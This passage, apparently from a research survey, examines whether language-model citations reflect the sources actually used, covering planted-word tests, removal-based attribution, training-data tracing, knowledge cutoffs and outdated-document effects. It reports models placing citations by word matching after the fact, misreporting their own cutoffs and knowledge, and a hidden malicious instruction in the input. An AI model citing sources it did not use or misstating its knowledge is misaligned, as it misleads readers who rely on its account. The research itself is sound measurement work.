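The first three sets use passages from Wikipedia. RAGTruth uses other web text and produces longer answers, and Khan and Bhuyan can't tell which of these differences explains its low rate. They also give a pooled rate of 10.7%, which they call exploratory. The counts in the table add up to 170 of 1,987, or 8.6%, and the plain average of the four rates is 10.2%, so it is unclear how they got 10.7%. Because the sets differ so much, a pooled rate depends mostly on how many claims came from each.

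The control made the most difference in a third version, where Khan and Bhuyan planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence. When they counted any citation of that passage in the new answer, the planted words lowered the rate by 10 to 21 percentage points, from 100% in the control to between 79% and 90%. The control rate was 100% because they had selected passages that the original answer cited. Without the control, the raw rate would look like very frequent post-rationalization. When they counted only citations attached to the matching sentence, the planted words raised the rate by 11 to 20 points, although only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate.

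Wallat and colleagues' original experiment had no such control. It used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give answers with citations. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. Selection may account for part of the 55%, but it doesn't explain the 57%. However, Command R+ can attach several citations to one phrase, so it may sometimes have cited the altered document alongside the original source instead of replacing it. Khan and Bhuyan's format allows one citation per sentence, which makes their test stricter.

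They also tested whether training a model to answer correctly makes its citations more faithful. Other researchers had trained three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. Across the four sets of questions, the agents' rates differed from the original model's by between −1.6 and +4.3 points. The only statistically significant difference was a worse result for R-Search, whose rate was 3.0 points higher on RAGTruth. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points, so it could have missed a small improvement. The agents were also limited to five fixed passages, whereas they could search for more during training. Still, the lack of improvement is unsurprising, since the training never rewarded a model for citing the passage it had used.

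### What a moved citation shows

Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on the Wikipedia questions. Their experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that four matching words are sometimes enough to determine where this model puts a citation. It doesn't show that the model ignored the Ledger article when first citing it, because the model may have taken the answer from that article both times and then placed the citation by matching words.

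For the same reason, the true rate of unfaithful citations could be higher or lower than the measured rate. The measured rate may count citations that moved but were faithful before the words were added, and it may miss unfaithful citations that stayed, for instance because the original passage matched the answer's wording better than the altered passage did.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing the altered passage might count as following the instructions, because the prompt limited the model to the passages and the altered one now contains words from the claim. This explanation is weak in the Ledger case, because the planted fragment ends before the name of the role. Other fragments may be more complete, and Khan and Bhuyan did not check a sample of the moved citations by hand. They also always planted the words at the end of the passage, so a tendency to cite text in that position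 could have affected the result. The model has 7 billion parameters and dates from 2024, so its results are a poor guide to how often today's leading systems would do the same.

Evidence from inside another small model makes word matching a plausible explanation. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the same question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They copied activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more likely to start a citation. Citation depended heavily on whether a name in the question also appeared in the document. In one example, the relevant document was "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and the question asked for Uganda's capital. Copying the activations at the word "Uganda" in the question could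 switch the citation on or off, even though the question was the same in both runs.

The activations at the answer were not among the most decisive for the citation. One would expect them to be decisive if the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from it. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that the model may choose the citation in a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer. They can't show that the two processes are separate, because they did not trace how the model produced the answer.

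### Attribution by removal

A more direct way to test the causal condition is to remove a passage and measure how the answer changes. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used version of this method. The paper distinguishes contributive attribution, which identifies the text that led the model to a statement, from corroborative attribution, which identifies text that supports the statement. The two can differ even when the model relied on its input. If a model misreads a passage and makes a false claim as a result, no passage supports the claim, but removing passages can still identify the one it misread.

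The simplest test is leave-one-out. Software keeps the model's original answer fixed, removes one passage from the input and computes how probable that answer now is. It then puts the passage back and removes the next one. A large fall in probability means the answer depended on the passage. Testing hundreds of passages, or testing sentence by sentence, takes hundreds of runs.

ContextCite needs fewer runs because each one removes a random selection of the units, on average half of them. It then fits a simple model to the results:

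log-odds of the answer ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here vᵢ is 1 if unit i was in the input and 0 if it was not, and the weight wᵢ is that unit's score. Log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), suit a sum of weights better than a probability does because they can take any value, not just values between 0 and 1. The fitting method, LASSO, pushes most weights to zero, on the assumption that only a few units matter for any one statement. In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, 32 runs were enough for an input of 98 sentences.

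The researchers tested ContextCite's scores by removing the highest-scoring sentences and measuring how far the probability of the answer fell. Across three sets of tasks and two small models, ContextCite matched or beat alternatives based on the model's attention weights or on the similarity between source and answer. It also ranked a malicious instruction hidden in the input as the most influential sentence in more than 95% of cases. A model also judged whether its own answer was correct more accurately when given only the highest-scoring sentences than when given the whole input. These results suggest combining removal with a support check, because a claim is suspect if the text that produced it doesn't support it.

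Removing text can also change more than the tester intends. If someone deletes the middle sentence of "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco", the word "he" now refers to John. Deleting passage 2 may turn passage 3 into passage 2, so that an answer citing "[3]" becomes improbable only because the numbering changed. *The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026) avoids this by keeping each document's identifier fixed. A third problem arises when an answer has several sentences. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second sentence follows from the first, so removing the source of the birth year may not affect the second sentence.

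### Two copies of one fact

Suppose someone asks a model how old an architect was when her bridge opened. Passage A gives her birth year as 1890, and passages B and C both give the opening year as 1932. The model answers "42". To work this out from the passages, it needs A and at least one of B and C, so suppose the probability of "42" is 90% when it has these and 10% otherwise.

Removing A lowers the probability by 80 percentage points. Removing only B or only C has no effect, because the other still gives the opening year. Leave-one-out therefore scores B and C at zero, as if the model had used neither, even though removing both lowers the probability by 80 points.

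The table compares leave-one-out with two other ways of scoring the passages. The linear fit works like ContextCite, except that it uses all eight combinations of passages, has no LASSO penalty and predicts the probability directly so that the numbers are easier to read. The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, is the average amount a passage raises the probability when it is added, taken over every order in which the passages can be added one at a time. B raises the probability in only one of the six orders, when A comes first and C last, so its score is 80 ÷ 6, or about 13.

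| Passage | Leave-one-out | Linear fit | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (birth year) | 80 | 60 | 53 |
| B (opening year) | 0 | 20 | 13 |
| C (opening year) | 0 | 20 | 13 |

The linear fit divides the credit between B and C. If C had not been in the input, B would have scored 40. The fit also predicts that the probability will fall to 70% without B, but it stays at 90%. For an empty input, the fit predicts −10%, which is impossible. Fitting log-odds instead would prevent impossible predictions but wouldn't make the fit accurate, because no sum of separate contributions can express "B or C". Cohen-Wang and colleagues name this as a likely failure of their method and suggest holding back a few runs to test the fitted model's predictions.

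Shapley values always add up to the total change, here 80 points, but they take a lot of computation because three passages have eight combinations and twenty have more than a million. Software can sample random orders instead, but *TracLLM* (2025) notes that a small sample is inaccurate and a large one is slow. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) also compares Shapley values with leave-one-out and gives an example in which redundancy makes leave-one-out fail. *MaxShapley* (2025) greatly reduces the computation by having a language model score how well each source supports each key point in the answer. That may be a fair way to share credit among publishers, but it goes back to measuring support, so a source that the model never used could still receive credit.

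Other work reduces the computation that leave-one-out requires. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates the results with shortcuts, such as using a smaller model as a stand-in and testing groups of text before the individual parts. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) prove that they can estimate every leave-one-out value to within an error proportional to ε, using a number of model evaluations that grows as √log(1/ε)/ε, however long the input is. The proof assumes a condition they call stability, which limits the combined effects of removing several pieces of text. They tested the method on a model with one billion parameters. Faster estimates don't solve the problem of redundancy, because even a perfect estimate of leave-one-out would give B and C a score of zero.

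Redundancy is common in real documents. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, examined questions about long documents with charts and tables. In one benchmark, about 20% of the questions depended on a fact that also appeared somewhere other than the location the benchmark listed. For financial reports the share was 54%, since the same figure may appear in several statements and again in a summary. They then covered up the listed location, and afterwards every known copy, on questions that each model had answered correctly:

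| Model | Still correct with the listed location covered | Still correct with every known copy covered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86% | 31% |
| InternVL3-8B | 77% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76% | 20% |

Depending on the model, 41% to 56% of the answers passed the first test and failed the second. Someone who ran only the first test would have wrongly concluded that these answers did not depend on the document. Each percentage is based on only 25 to 32 questions, and some answers passed the second test because the value was still visible in a figure or logo. But covering an equal area of random text changed no more than about 10% of answers, so the loss of text alone can't explain the difference between the two tests.

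Yuan and colleagues also ran ContextCite on these documents and found the same division of credit as in the bridge example. When a fact had a copy, the listed location received about a third of the score it would have had without one, while all the copies together received roughly a full score.

A tester can avoid the problem by finding all the copies and removing them together. Yuan and colleagues automated this with a model that looks for other places where the same fact appears. Their software found only about half the pages with copies, but those were enough to close 78% of the gap between covering one location and covering all of them. Even a perfect version would show only that the answer depends on the fact. If B and C both give the opening year, no combination of removals can show which one the model read, so the test can't confirm that a citation of B is faithful.

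### Facts the model already knows

A model's weights can contain another copy of a fact, and a tester can't remove that copy by editing the input. If the model learned in training that the bridge opened in 1932, removing both B and C may not change the answer, even though the model may have read the year in B when B was present.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, created this situation deliberately. They trained three open models further on a collection of cybersecurity documents, then gave them questions with passages from that collection and from another that they had left out of the training. After the training, the scores from ContextCite and two other methods based on the answer's probability shifted downwards. They also used the scores of four methods to sort passages by whether the extra training had included their content.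 The best result was 52% correct, when guessing would give 50%. None of the four methods was designed for this task, and Trinh and colleagues devised the sorting rules themselves, but the result shows that a low score can't separate an unused passage from one whose content the model already knew.

*ProvenAI* (2026) reports a case with this ambiguity. A model correctly answered that the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, and it cited exactly the two documents that the benchmark listed as evidence. Removing one of the cited documents had little effect, but removing any of seven uncited documents changed the answer or its citations. The small effect may mean that the citation was unfaithful, or that the model already knew one director's nationality. The effect of the uncited documents is also hard to interpret, because irrelevant text can change a model's output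 without contributing any information to it.

A large fall in probability is therefore better evidence that a model used a passage than a small fall is evidence that it did not. For facts the model may already know, a tester can use Wallat and colleagues' other prediction and change the fact instead of deleting it. If B and C both give the opening year as 1935 and the answer becomes "45", the model must have taken the year from the input, because its weights would have supplied 1932. The tester has to change every copy of the fact. The result strictly applies only to the altered documents, because a conflict between the input and the weights may affect which one the model relies on.

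## Can an uncited claim be traced to training data?

Changing the supplied documents can suggest that an answer came from the model's weights, but it doesn't show which training documents the answer came from. The "provenance" of such an answer could mean a training document that contains the same words, one that states the same fact, or one that made the model more likely to give this answer. These are often different documents. Influence is also harder to test for a training document than for a passage in the input, because removing a training document requires retraining the model.

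### Searching for the same words

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches for an answer's exact words in the training data of OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Ai2 publishes the data along with the models. The training data for OLMo-2-32B-Instruct comes to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, far too much to scan for each answer.

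The tool therefore uses an index called a suffix array. A suffix is all the text from one position to the end of the corpus. Sorting the suffixes puts every occurrence of a phrase side by side, much as a dictionary groups the words that begin with "prov". Software can then find a phrase in about 40 steps by repeatedly halving the part of the sorted list left to search.

For each position in the answer, the software looks up the text from that position to the end. The corpus almost never contains all of this text, but the lookup finds where it would be in the sorted list. One of the two entries next to that place must share at least as long an opening with the text as any other entry does. A single lookup therefore gives the longest match starting at that position, and the software can run the lookups for all positions in parallel.

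A match counts only if it consists of whole words, stays within one sentence and line, and is not part of a longer match. Many matches are still stock phrases, so the software multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the smallest products, which favours long matches with rare words. It keeps about one match for every 20 tokens, or 23 for an answer of 458 tokens, the average length in Liu and colleagues' test on 98 conversations. It then fetches up to ten documents per match and ranks them with BM25, a standard search formula that scores a document by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. In that test, finding the matches and fetching the documents took an average of 4.46 seconds per answer.

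In one example, OLMo wrote "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair". The tool found these words in training documents, which a reader could open to check the claim. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating such documents as causes of the answer or as citations for it. A document can contain the same words in a joke or a denial, and the model may have learned the fact from other documents that word it differently. A language model judged 63% of the top-ranked documents to be on topic.

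The matches may also miss the most important part of the answer. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the tool to moral judgments by OLMo-2-32B and found that 86% of the matched tokens were in the model's reasoning and only about 1% in the decision. Decisions are probably much shorter than the reasoning, which would explain some of the gap, but the matches still give little help to a reader who wants a source for the decision.

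Exact matching also fails when the model has reworded its source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested this by renaming identifiers, such as variable names, in pieces of code. OLMoTrace did well on fragments of 7 tokens, which rarely contained a renamed identifier. On fragments of more than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points below a rival method, on a scale where 100 means the true source always ranks first. Longer fragments should be easier to trace, but each renamed identifier breaks the exact match.

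### Estimating a document's influence

Influence functions estimate how the probability of an answer would change if the training data had lacked a particular document. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard formula:

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is the training document, z′ is the question with its answer, and L is the loss, which is lower when the model gives a text a higher probability. The gradient ∇L(z) has one number for each weight, which shows how the loss on the document would change if that weight rose slightly. Training on the document moves the weights in the direction opposite to this gradient. ∇L(z′) is the corresponding gradient for the question and answer. If the two gradients point the same way, training on the document also made the answer more probable.

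The Hessian, H, describes how the loss on the whole training set curves as the weights change. Its inverse reduces the score in directions where changing the weights would sharply increase the loss on the other documents. Dividing the result by the number of training documents gives the estimated fall in the answer's log-probability if z were left out of the training set.

Suppose a model has two weights. The answer's gradient is (1, 1), document A's is (2, 0) and document B's is (0, 2). Without the Hessian, both documents score 2. If the loss curves ten times as sharply along the second weight, H⁻¹ multiplies the first number in each document's gradient by 1 and the second by 0.1. A still scores 2, but B scores 0.2, because the other documents would keep the second weight close to its current value even without B.

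For a model with 8 billion weights, H has 64 quintillion entries, too many to store or invert. Methods such as K-FAC and TrackStar therefore replace it with a simpler matrix, for instance by treating the model's layers as independent. Each gradient is also large, with as many numbers as the model has weights. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers, but its index of 365 million passages still takes up 87 terabytes. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) reports that ranking all the training data for one question takes about as much computation as the original training, so it ranks a sample of 5 million documents instead.

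The formula also assumes that training reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens. Some studies of large models, including the one by Ruis and colleagues, cover only the first stage of training, not the later training that turns a model into an assistant. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) was the first study to use the method on models with at least 810 million parameters. It cautions that its results don't explain why the finished assistant gave one response rather than another.

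With a small model, researchers can measure the effect of one document directly. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained a 124-million-parameter model from scratch 32 times and inserted a 194-token passage early in some of the runs. Fifty training steps later, models that had seen the passage gave its tokens about 4% more probability than models that had not. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect a difference for either of the two passages they tested this way. For one passage, the final test was too weak to detect even the original effect, so only the other gives good evidence that the effect faded. Still, the influence of a document that a model saw once may be too small to measure.

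### Stating a fact and influencing the answer

*TRAK* (2023) uses the term "fact tracing" for finding the training examples that cause a model to state a fact. Chang and colleagues tested whether these examples state the fact themselves. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 365 million web passages and took 5,415 facts, each written as a sentence to complete, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:". For each fact, they used several methods to choose ten passages from the training data.

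Chang and colleagues scored the choices in two ways. They had a language model check whether any of the ten passages stated the fact. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on each passage and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

| Method of choosing passages | Facts stated in at least one of the ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
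|---|---|---|
| BM25 (shared words) | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Gecko (similar meaning) | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar (estimated influence) | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but the passages TrackStar found raised the probability two and a half times as much as BM25's. In a separate test on Wikipedia, sentences labelled as stating the fact raised the probability by only 0.52 points, while those TrackStar chose raised it by 0.90.

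The second score somewhat favours TrackStar, because one training step moves the weights along a passage's gradient and TrackStar selects passages whose gradients resemble the answer's. The score also measures what a passage would add to the finished model, which may differ from what it contributed during training. If the model learned a fact from a passage early on, training on that passage again may add little.

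But the two sets of passages also differ because a model can reach an answer without relying on a document that states it. When Chang and colleagues' model completed a sentence about the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema, the top passage stated that he was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a reasonable guess. The model also correctly gave Addis Ababa as the place where Alemayehu Shumye died, but the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, so the model may have guessed from the name. Other results look like noise, such as a page about a gaming podcast that ranked first for the city where Cadillac was founded. The score therefore doesn't show whether an irrelevant-looking passage means that the model guessed or that the method failed.

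Sindlinger and colleagues used retraining to find facts that depended on particular text. They trained one small model on Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France. They also removed many sentences that mentioned only one part. Of the roughly 660 facts that the first model learned, the second still learned about 400. The filter may have missed some sentences, but the result suggests that models can often infer a fact from related text.

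Sindlinger and colleagues examined the ten sentences with the highest influence scores for each of the 261 facts that the second model did not know. Only 19% of these sentences mentioned both parts of the fact, while 66% mentioned just one. Some were fragments, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." These probably ranked highly because the scoring method gives more weight to each word in a short text.

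Experiments on larger models support the same conclusion. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) repeated short stretches of training for two OLMo 2 models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and tested facts that the models had first learned in those stretches. When they replaced every document that mentioned both parts of a fact, accuracy fell but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above that of always guessing the most common answer. To stop the learning completely, they had to replace every document that mentioned either part, which was 17% to 44% of the documents in a stretch. Documents from earlier in training may also have helped the models learn these facts.

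Ruis and colleagues studied models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. The answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's. The larger model's questions were more obscure, and the sample left out most of the training data, so the true shares could be higher. Some documents that contained the answer were in Spanish or Portuguese, so a search for the words of an English answer would miss them.

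For mathematical questions, the 500 documents almost never contained the answer, but they often showed how to work it out, for example with code that calculates the slope of a line. A model may therefore calculate an answer that no training document states.

### Facts with thousands of sources

Redundancy makes influence hard to detect in the training data, as it does in the input. If ten thousand documents state a fact, removing one of them hardly changes the answer. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) makes a similar point about memorisation. When a text has near-duplicates in the training data, the effect of removing only that text understates how much of it a model has memorised.

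In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how repeating a fact across documents affects tracing. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model further on invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. When only one document stated each fact, the method from *TRAK* ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. When 50 documents stated it, fewer than 10% of them appeared in the top 50. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. BM25, a keyword search method, did well throughout because each function had a distinctive name.

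Yu and colleagues trace part of the failure to the way most methods compute the gradient. Each token's contribution is multiplied by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave the token. If the model predicts the key word of a fact with 99% confidence, this factor reduces the word's contribution to a hundredth, while less predictable but irrelevant words keep most of theirs. Yu and colleagues removed the factor by using log-odds instead of log-probability, and scored each document by only its ten highest-scoring tokens. Across six methods, the average share of correct documents recovered rose by 35 to 72 percentage points.

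They also tested the new loss on an older set of facts by deleting the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retraining. Accuracy fell by 8% with the original scores and by 40% with the log-odds scores, which is good evidence that the new loss helps find documents that matter to the answer. But these experiments used small collections of text, and *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) still describes finding the most influential training data as a fundamental open problem.

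A developer can also prepare for tracing before training a model. In *DebugLM* (2026), the model learns to write a source tag with its answer. The tag identifies one of several training datasets, which narrows the search but doesn't lead to a particular document.

### Closed models and missing traces

Text matching requires access to the training data, and influence functions require access to both the data and the weights. Ai2 states that OLMoTrace can work with any model whose training data is accessible. Outsiders therefore cannot run such searches on the leading commercial models, or on models whose developers release the weights but not the data. A company could search its own data and publish the results, but outsiders could not check them.

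Outsiders can sometimes show that a closed model was trained on a particular text. *Verbatim Recall In LLMs* (Tishler, 2026) describes an experiment in which commercial models reproduced long passages from copyrighted books after further training. However, the experiment required knowing which books to test, and finding that a model has memorised a book doesn't show that the book influenced a given answer.

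Even with open data, a trace may not reach an original source. Ai2's *Olmo 3*, which announces a newer model family, promises "full traceability back to training data". But argmin's *Open and Shut* (2026) points out that Olmo's training data includes mathematics written by Qwen and reasoning written by GPT-4, and that neither model's training data is public. A match in one of those texts therefore leads only to another model's output.

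When a model answers from its weights alone, nobody can currently identify the training documents behind most of its claims. A record of the answer can still include the model and its version, the date its training data ended if the developer publishes it, and the fact that the model received no documents. The record should then list the claim's origin as "model weights, training source unknown". Asking the model where it learned the claim doesn't help, because that reply also comes from its weights.

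The record should also show whether a search found nothing or was never run. If someone searched, the record should include the corpus and the method, since an exact search would miss a reworded source. If the search found a match, the record can show that a particular document contains the same words, but not that the answer came from it. If someone later finds a document that supports the claim, the record should list it as support found after the answer and leave the origin as unknown.

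## Is the information behind an answer still valid?

The date a model's training data ended doesn't show whether a claim is still true, and neither do several other dates that people take as signs of freshness. Suppose a city charges €3 an hour for parking from 1 January 2025 and raises the fee to €4 on 1 March 2026. On 3 May 2026, someone asks a model for the fee, and it answers "€3" and cites a web page.

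| Date | In the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Training cutoff | June 2025 | When the model's training data ended, according to its developer |
| Publication | 10 January 2025 | When the page first appeared |
| Last modification | 5 April 2026 | When someone last changed anything on the page |
| Retrieval | 2 May 2026 | When the software fetched the page |
| Validity interval | 1 January 2025 to 28 February 2026 | When the fee was €3 |
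| Date of use | 3 May 2026 | When the reader relies on the answer |

The answer fails the freshness check because the €3 fee had expired before the date of use. The page looks current, since it was last modified and retrieved after the fee rose, but the April modification only corrected a typo, and retrieving a page does not update it.

Databases have long separated valid time, when a fact is true, from transaction time, when someone records it. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) applies the distinction to the stored memories of AI agents. If a city changes a €3 fee but its database records the new fee only on 20 March, anyone who consults the database before then will find €3 and no sign of a change. A search for newer information can only find changes that someone has already recorded.

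### When a model's knowledge ends

Developers usually publish a single training cutoff, but a model's knowledge can end at different dates for different subjects. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) define a model's effective cutoff for a resource, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version that best matches the model. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and measured each model's perplexity on every version. Perplexity is lower when the model predicts the text better, so they took the month with the lowest perplexity as the effective cutoff.

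The RedPajamas models were trained on a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but their perplexity was lowest on versions from around 2019. Cheng and colleagues traced this mismatch to the training data. A web crawl made in 2023 still contains many old pages, including old copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites, and software that removes duplicates misses copies with small differences. As a result, more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in the RedPajamas training data were versions from before 2023. Three older families of models did match the date of their Wikipedia copy, because the people who compiled their training data had deliberately included that copy three times.

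In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) tested newer models with 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 2, and an algorithm searched for dates at which the average score dropped. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later ones. Anthropic's stated cutoff of January 2025 is consistent with the second drop but doesn't indicate the first.

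Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such early drops may come from separate stages of training, but their results show a drop in the second half of February 2023 for five models from four developers. Four companies are unlikely to have all finished a stage of training in the same fortnight, so the cause may be something the models share, such as harder questions after that date or a change in what the public web contains.

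Llama 3.3 shows how much the effective cutoff can depend on the subject. Meta states a cutoff of December 2023, and the test using news questions gave about October 2023. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked the 70-billion-parameter version to pick the correct value of monthly US economic figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions from a short list. Its accuracy fell to chance for dates after mid-2021, two and a half years before the stated cutoff. On the same test, GPT-5's knowledge ended in the third quarter of 2024, matching OpenAI's stated cutoff. The two tests of Llama used different formats, so subject alone doesn't explain the gap between their results. But a major news event appears on far more web pages than one month's exchange rate, so it should be easier to learn.

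*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) reports that a model's knowledge can also extend up to a few months past its stated cutoff, and recommends using the release date as the strict upper limit. This limit holds only if the developer doesn't later add information through the system prompt, the standing instructions that a product places before each conversation.

The uncertainty matters most when a question doesn't look time-sensitive. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a blood lead level of 15 µg/dL in factory workers requires intervention. The model applied higher American thresholds and did not mention that the EU had set a limit at this level in February 2024. A European limit does not replace an American one, so a checker has to establish where a rule applies as well as when.

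### What a model reports about its own knowledge

Asking a model for its cutoff is unreliable. Grok-4 gave November 2023, a year earlier than the date its developer states and the news questions support. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, although its scores on the news questions did not drop until September 2023 and OpenAI's stated cutoff is later still. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) offers one possible reason, that "nothing in training selects for accurate self-models". A model's training data also comes mostly from before the model existed, so the data contains more about earlier models' cutoffs than about the model's own.

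Models are little better at reporting whether they know a particular fact. In a separate question, Qian and colleagues had each model choose a value and state whether it knew the answer or was guessing. GPT-5 claimed to know 38% of the facts, but it answered 76% correctly on the subset used to measure knowledge, which excludes figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. Guessing would score about 27% on this subset. GPT-5 also gave the correct value for 61% of the facts it said it did not know. The gap between claimed knowledge and accuracy was widest for share prices, where it claimed to know 5% and got 59% right.

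Llama 3.3 made the opposite mistake, claiming to know facts from as late as early 2023, seven quarters after its accuracy had collapsed. It claimed to know 53% of economic figures and got 32% right. So a reader can't treat a model's "I know this" as evidence that its information is recent enough, or its "I don't know" as evidence that the fact is too recent for its training data.

Telling a model to answer as of an earlier date changes its wording more than its knowledge. When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to assume it was the end of the month before the figure in question, it claimed to already know the outcome in 1% of its answers, down from 39%, but its accuracy barely moved, from 76% to 75%. It "predicted" Intel's closing price for January 2021 exactly, at $55.51. Because the model can still use later information, its answers may not show what a careful person could have concluded at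 the time.

### Estimating how quickly facts expire

If nobody knows when a fact stopped being true, a checker can estimate the chance that it still holds from how often facts of its kind change. The simplest estimate borrows the half-life from radioactive decay:

P(still true) = 2^(−t/h)

A fact still holds with probability 2^(−t/h), where t is the time since someone last confirmed it and h is the time in which half of such facts change. If half of the facts of a kind change within two years, one confirmed six months ago still holds with probability 2^(−0.25), or 0.84. After one year the probability is 0.71, and after four years 0.25. A checker can estimate h by rechecking a sample of previously confirmed facts. If 84% of them still hold after six months, h is about two years.

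For a parametric answer, t should run from the effective cutoff for the subject, not from the stated one. If the stated cutoff was six months ago but the model's knowledge of the subject ended two and a half years before that, the probability is 0.35 instead of 0.84. An answer with several claims is also less likely to be fully up to date than any one of them. If five claims each have a probability of 0.84 and change independently, the chance that all five still hold is 0.42.

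The formula assumes that every fact in the group has the same constant chance of changing, which is rarely true. If half the facts in a group never change and the other half all change within two years, then 50% are unchanged after two years and 50% after ten, but the formula gives 3% for ten years. The rate can also vary with circumstances. For example, the number of confirmed cases of a disease changes daily during an outbreak and hardly at all afterwards. *How often do Answers Change?* (2026) labels 4,031 questions by how often their answers change and by whether that frequency depends on context. Language models did significantly worse on the questions where it does.

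A known end date is better than any such estimate because it applies to the particular fact, while the estimate is for a group of facts. In the parking fee example, the half-life is two years and a page confirmed the fee on 10 January 2025. The estimate gives the page about a two-thirds chance of being right on 28 February 2026 and about the same chance on 1 March, although the page was right on the first day and wrong on the second.

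Some sources include the date when their information stops being valid, such as the last day of a tax year or the expiry date of a permit. In other cases, that date appears only in a later document. If courts had overturned doctrines like Chevron at a rate that gave them a half-life of forty years, a decay estimate would have given a five-year-old summary of Chevron a score of 0.92 both the day before and the day after the Supreme Court overruled it. Decay estimates are therefore most useful for deciding which claims to recheck first.

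### When an outdated document replaces a correct answer

Retrieval can make an answer less fresh than the model's own knowledge. Ahmed and colleagues measured this with 317 reversals, cases where an official source gave one answer and later guidance or law replaced it. The reversals cover medicine (87), law (100), software (60) and the policies of online platforms (70). Each has a question, the old and new answers, and a document supporting each answer.

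They call the effect stale-document poisoning, although nobody has tampered with the document. Its rate counts only questions that the model gets right on its own:

poisoning rate = correct answers that an outdated document turns wrong ÷ questions answered correctly without a document

In the mildest version of the test, the prompt gave a year and the old recommendation on one line under a neutral heading, followed by the question. On the medical questions, this turned 30% of Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers wrong and 37% of Qwen2.5-7B's. In the other three fields, the rates were 15% to 17% for Llama and 29% to 44% for Qwen. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge, the medical rates rose to 66% and 75%. These figures come from about 50 questions per model, but the direction is clear, since the instruction made 19 more answers wrong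 in each model and corrected none.

The main comparison across fields used this instruction and also labelled the outdated document "most current":

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

The larger models were not reliably safer. In the stress test where GPT-5.5 lost 74 of 83 correct medical answers, it lost only 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. Ahmed and colleagues report this test alongside the table's results, so its medical rate of 89% is better compared with the table than with the 30% and 37% from the neutral prompt. The high rates apply when a system strongly encourages a model to trust its documents. Many retrieval systems do so for a good reason,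 since the documents are supposed to correct the model's outdated knowledge. When the researchers supplied the up-to-date medical document instead, six open models corrected 97% to 100% of the answers they had got wrong without it.

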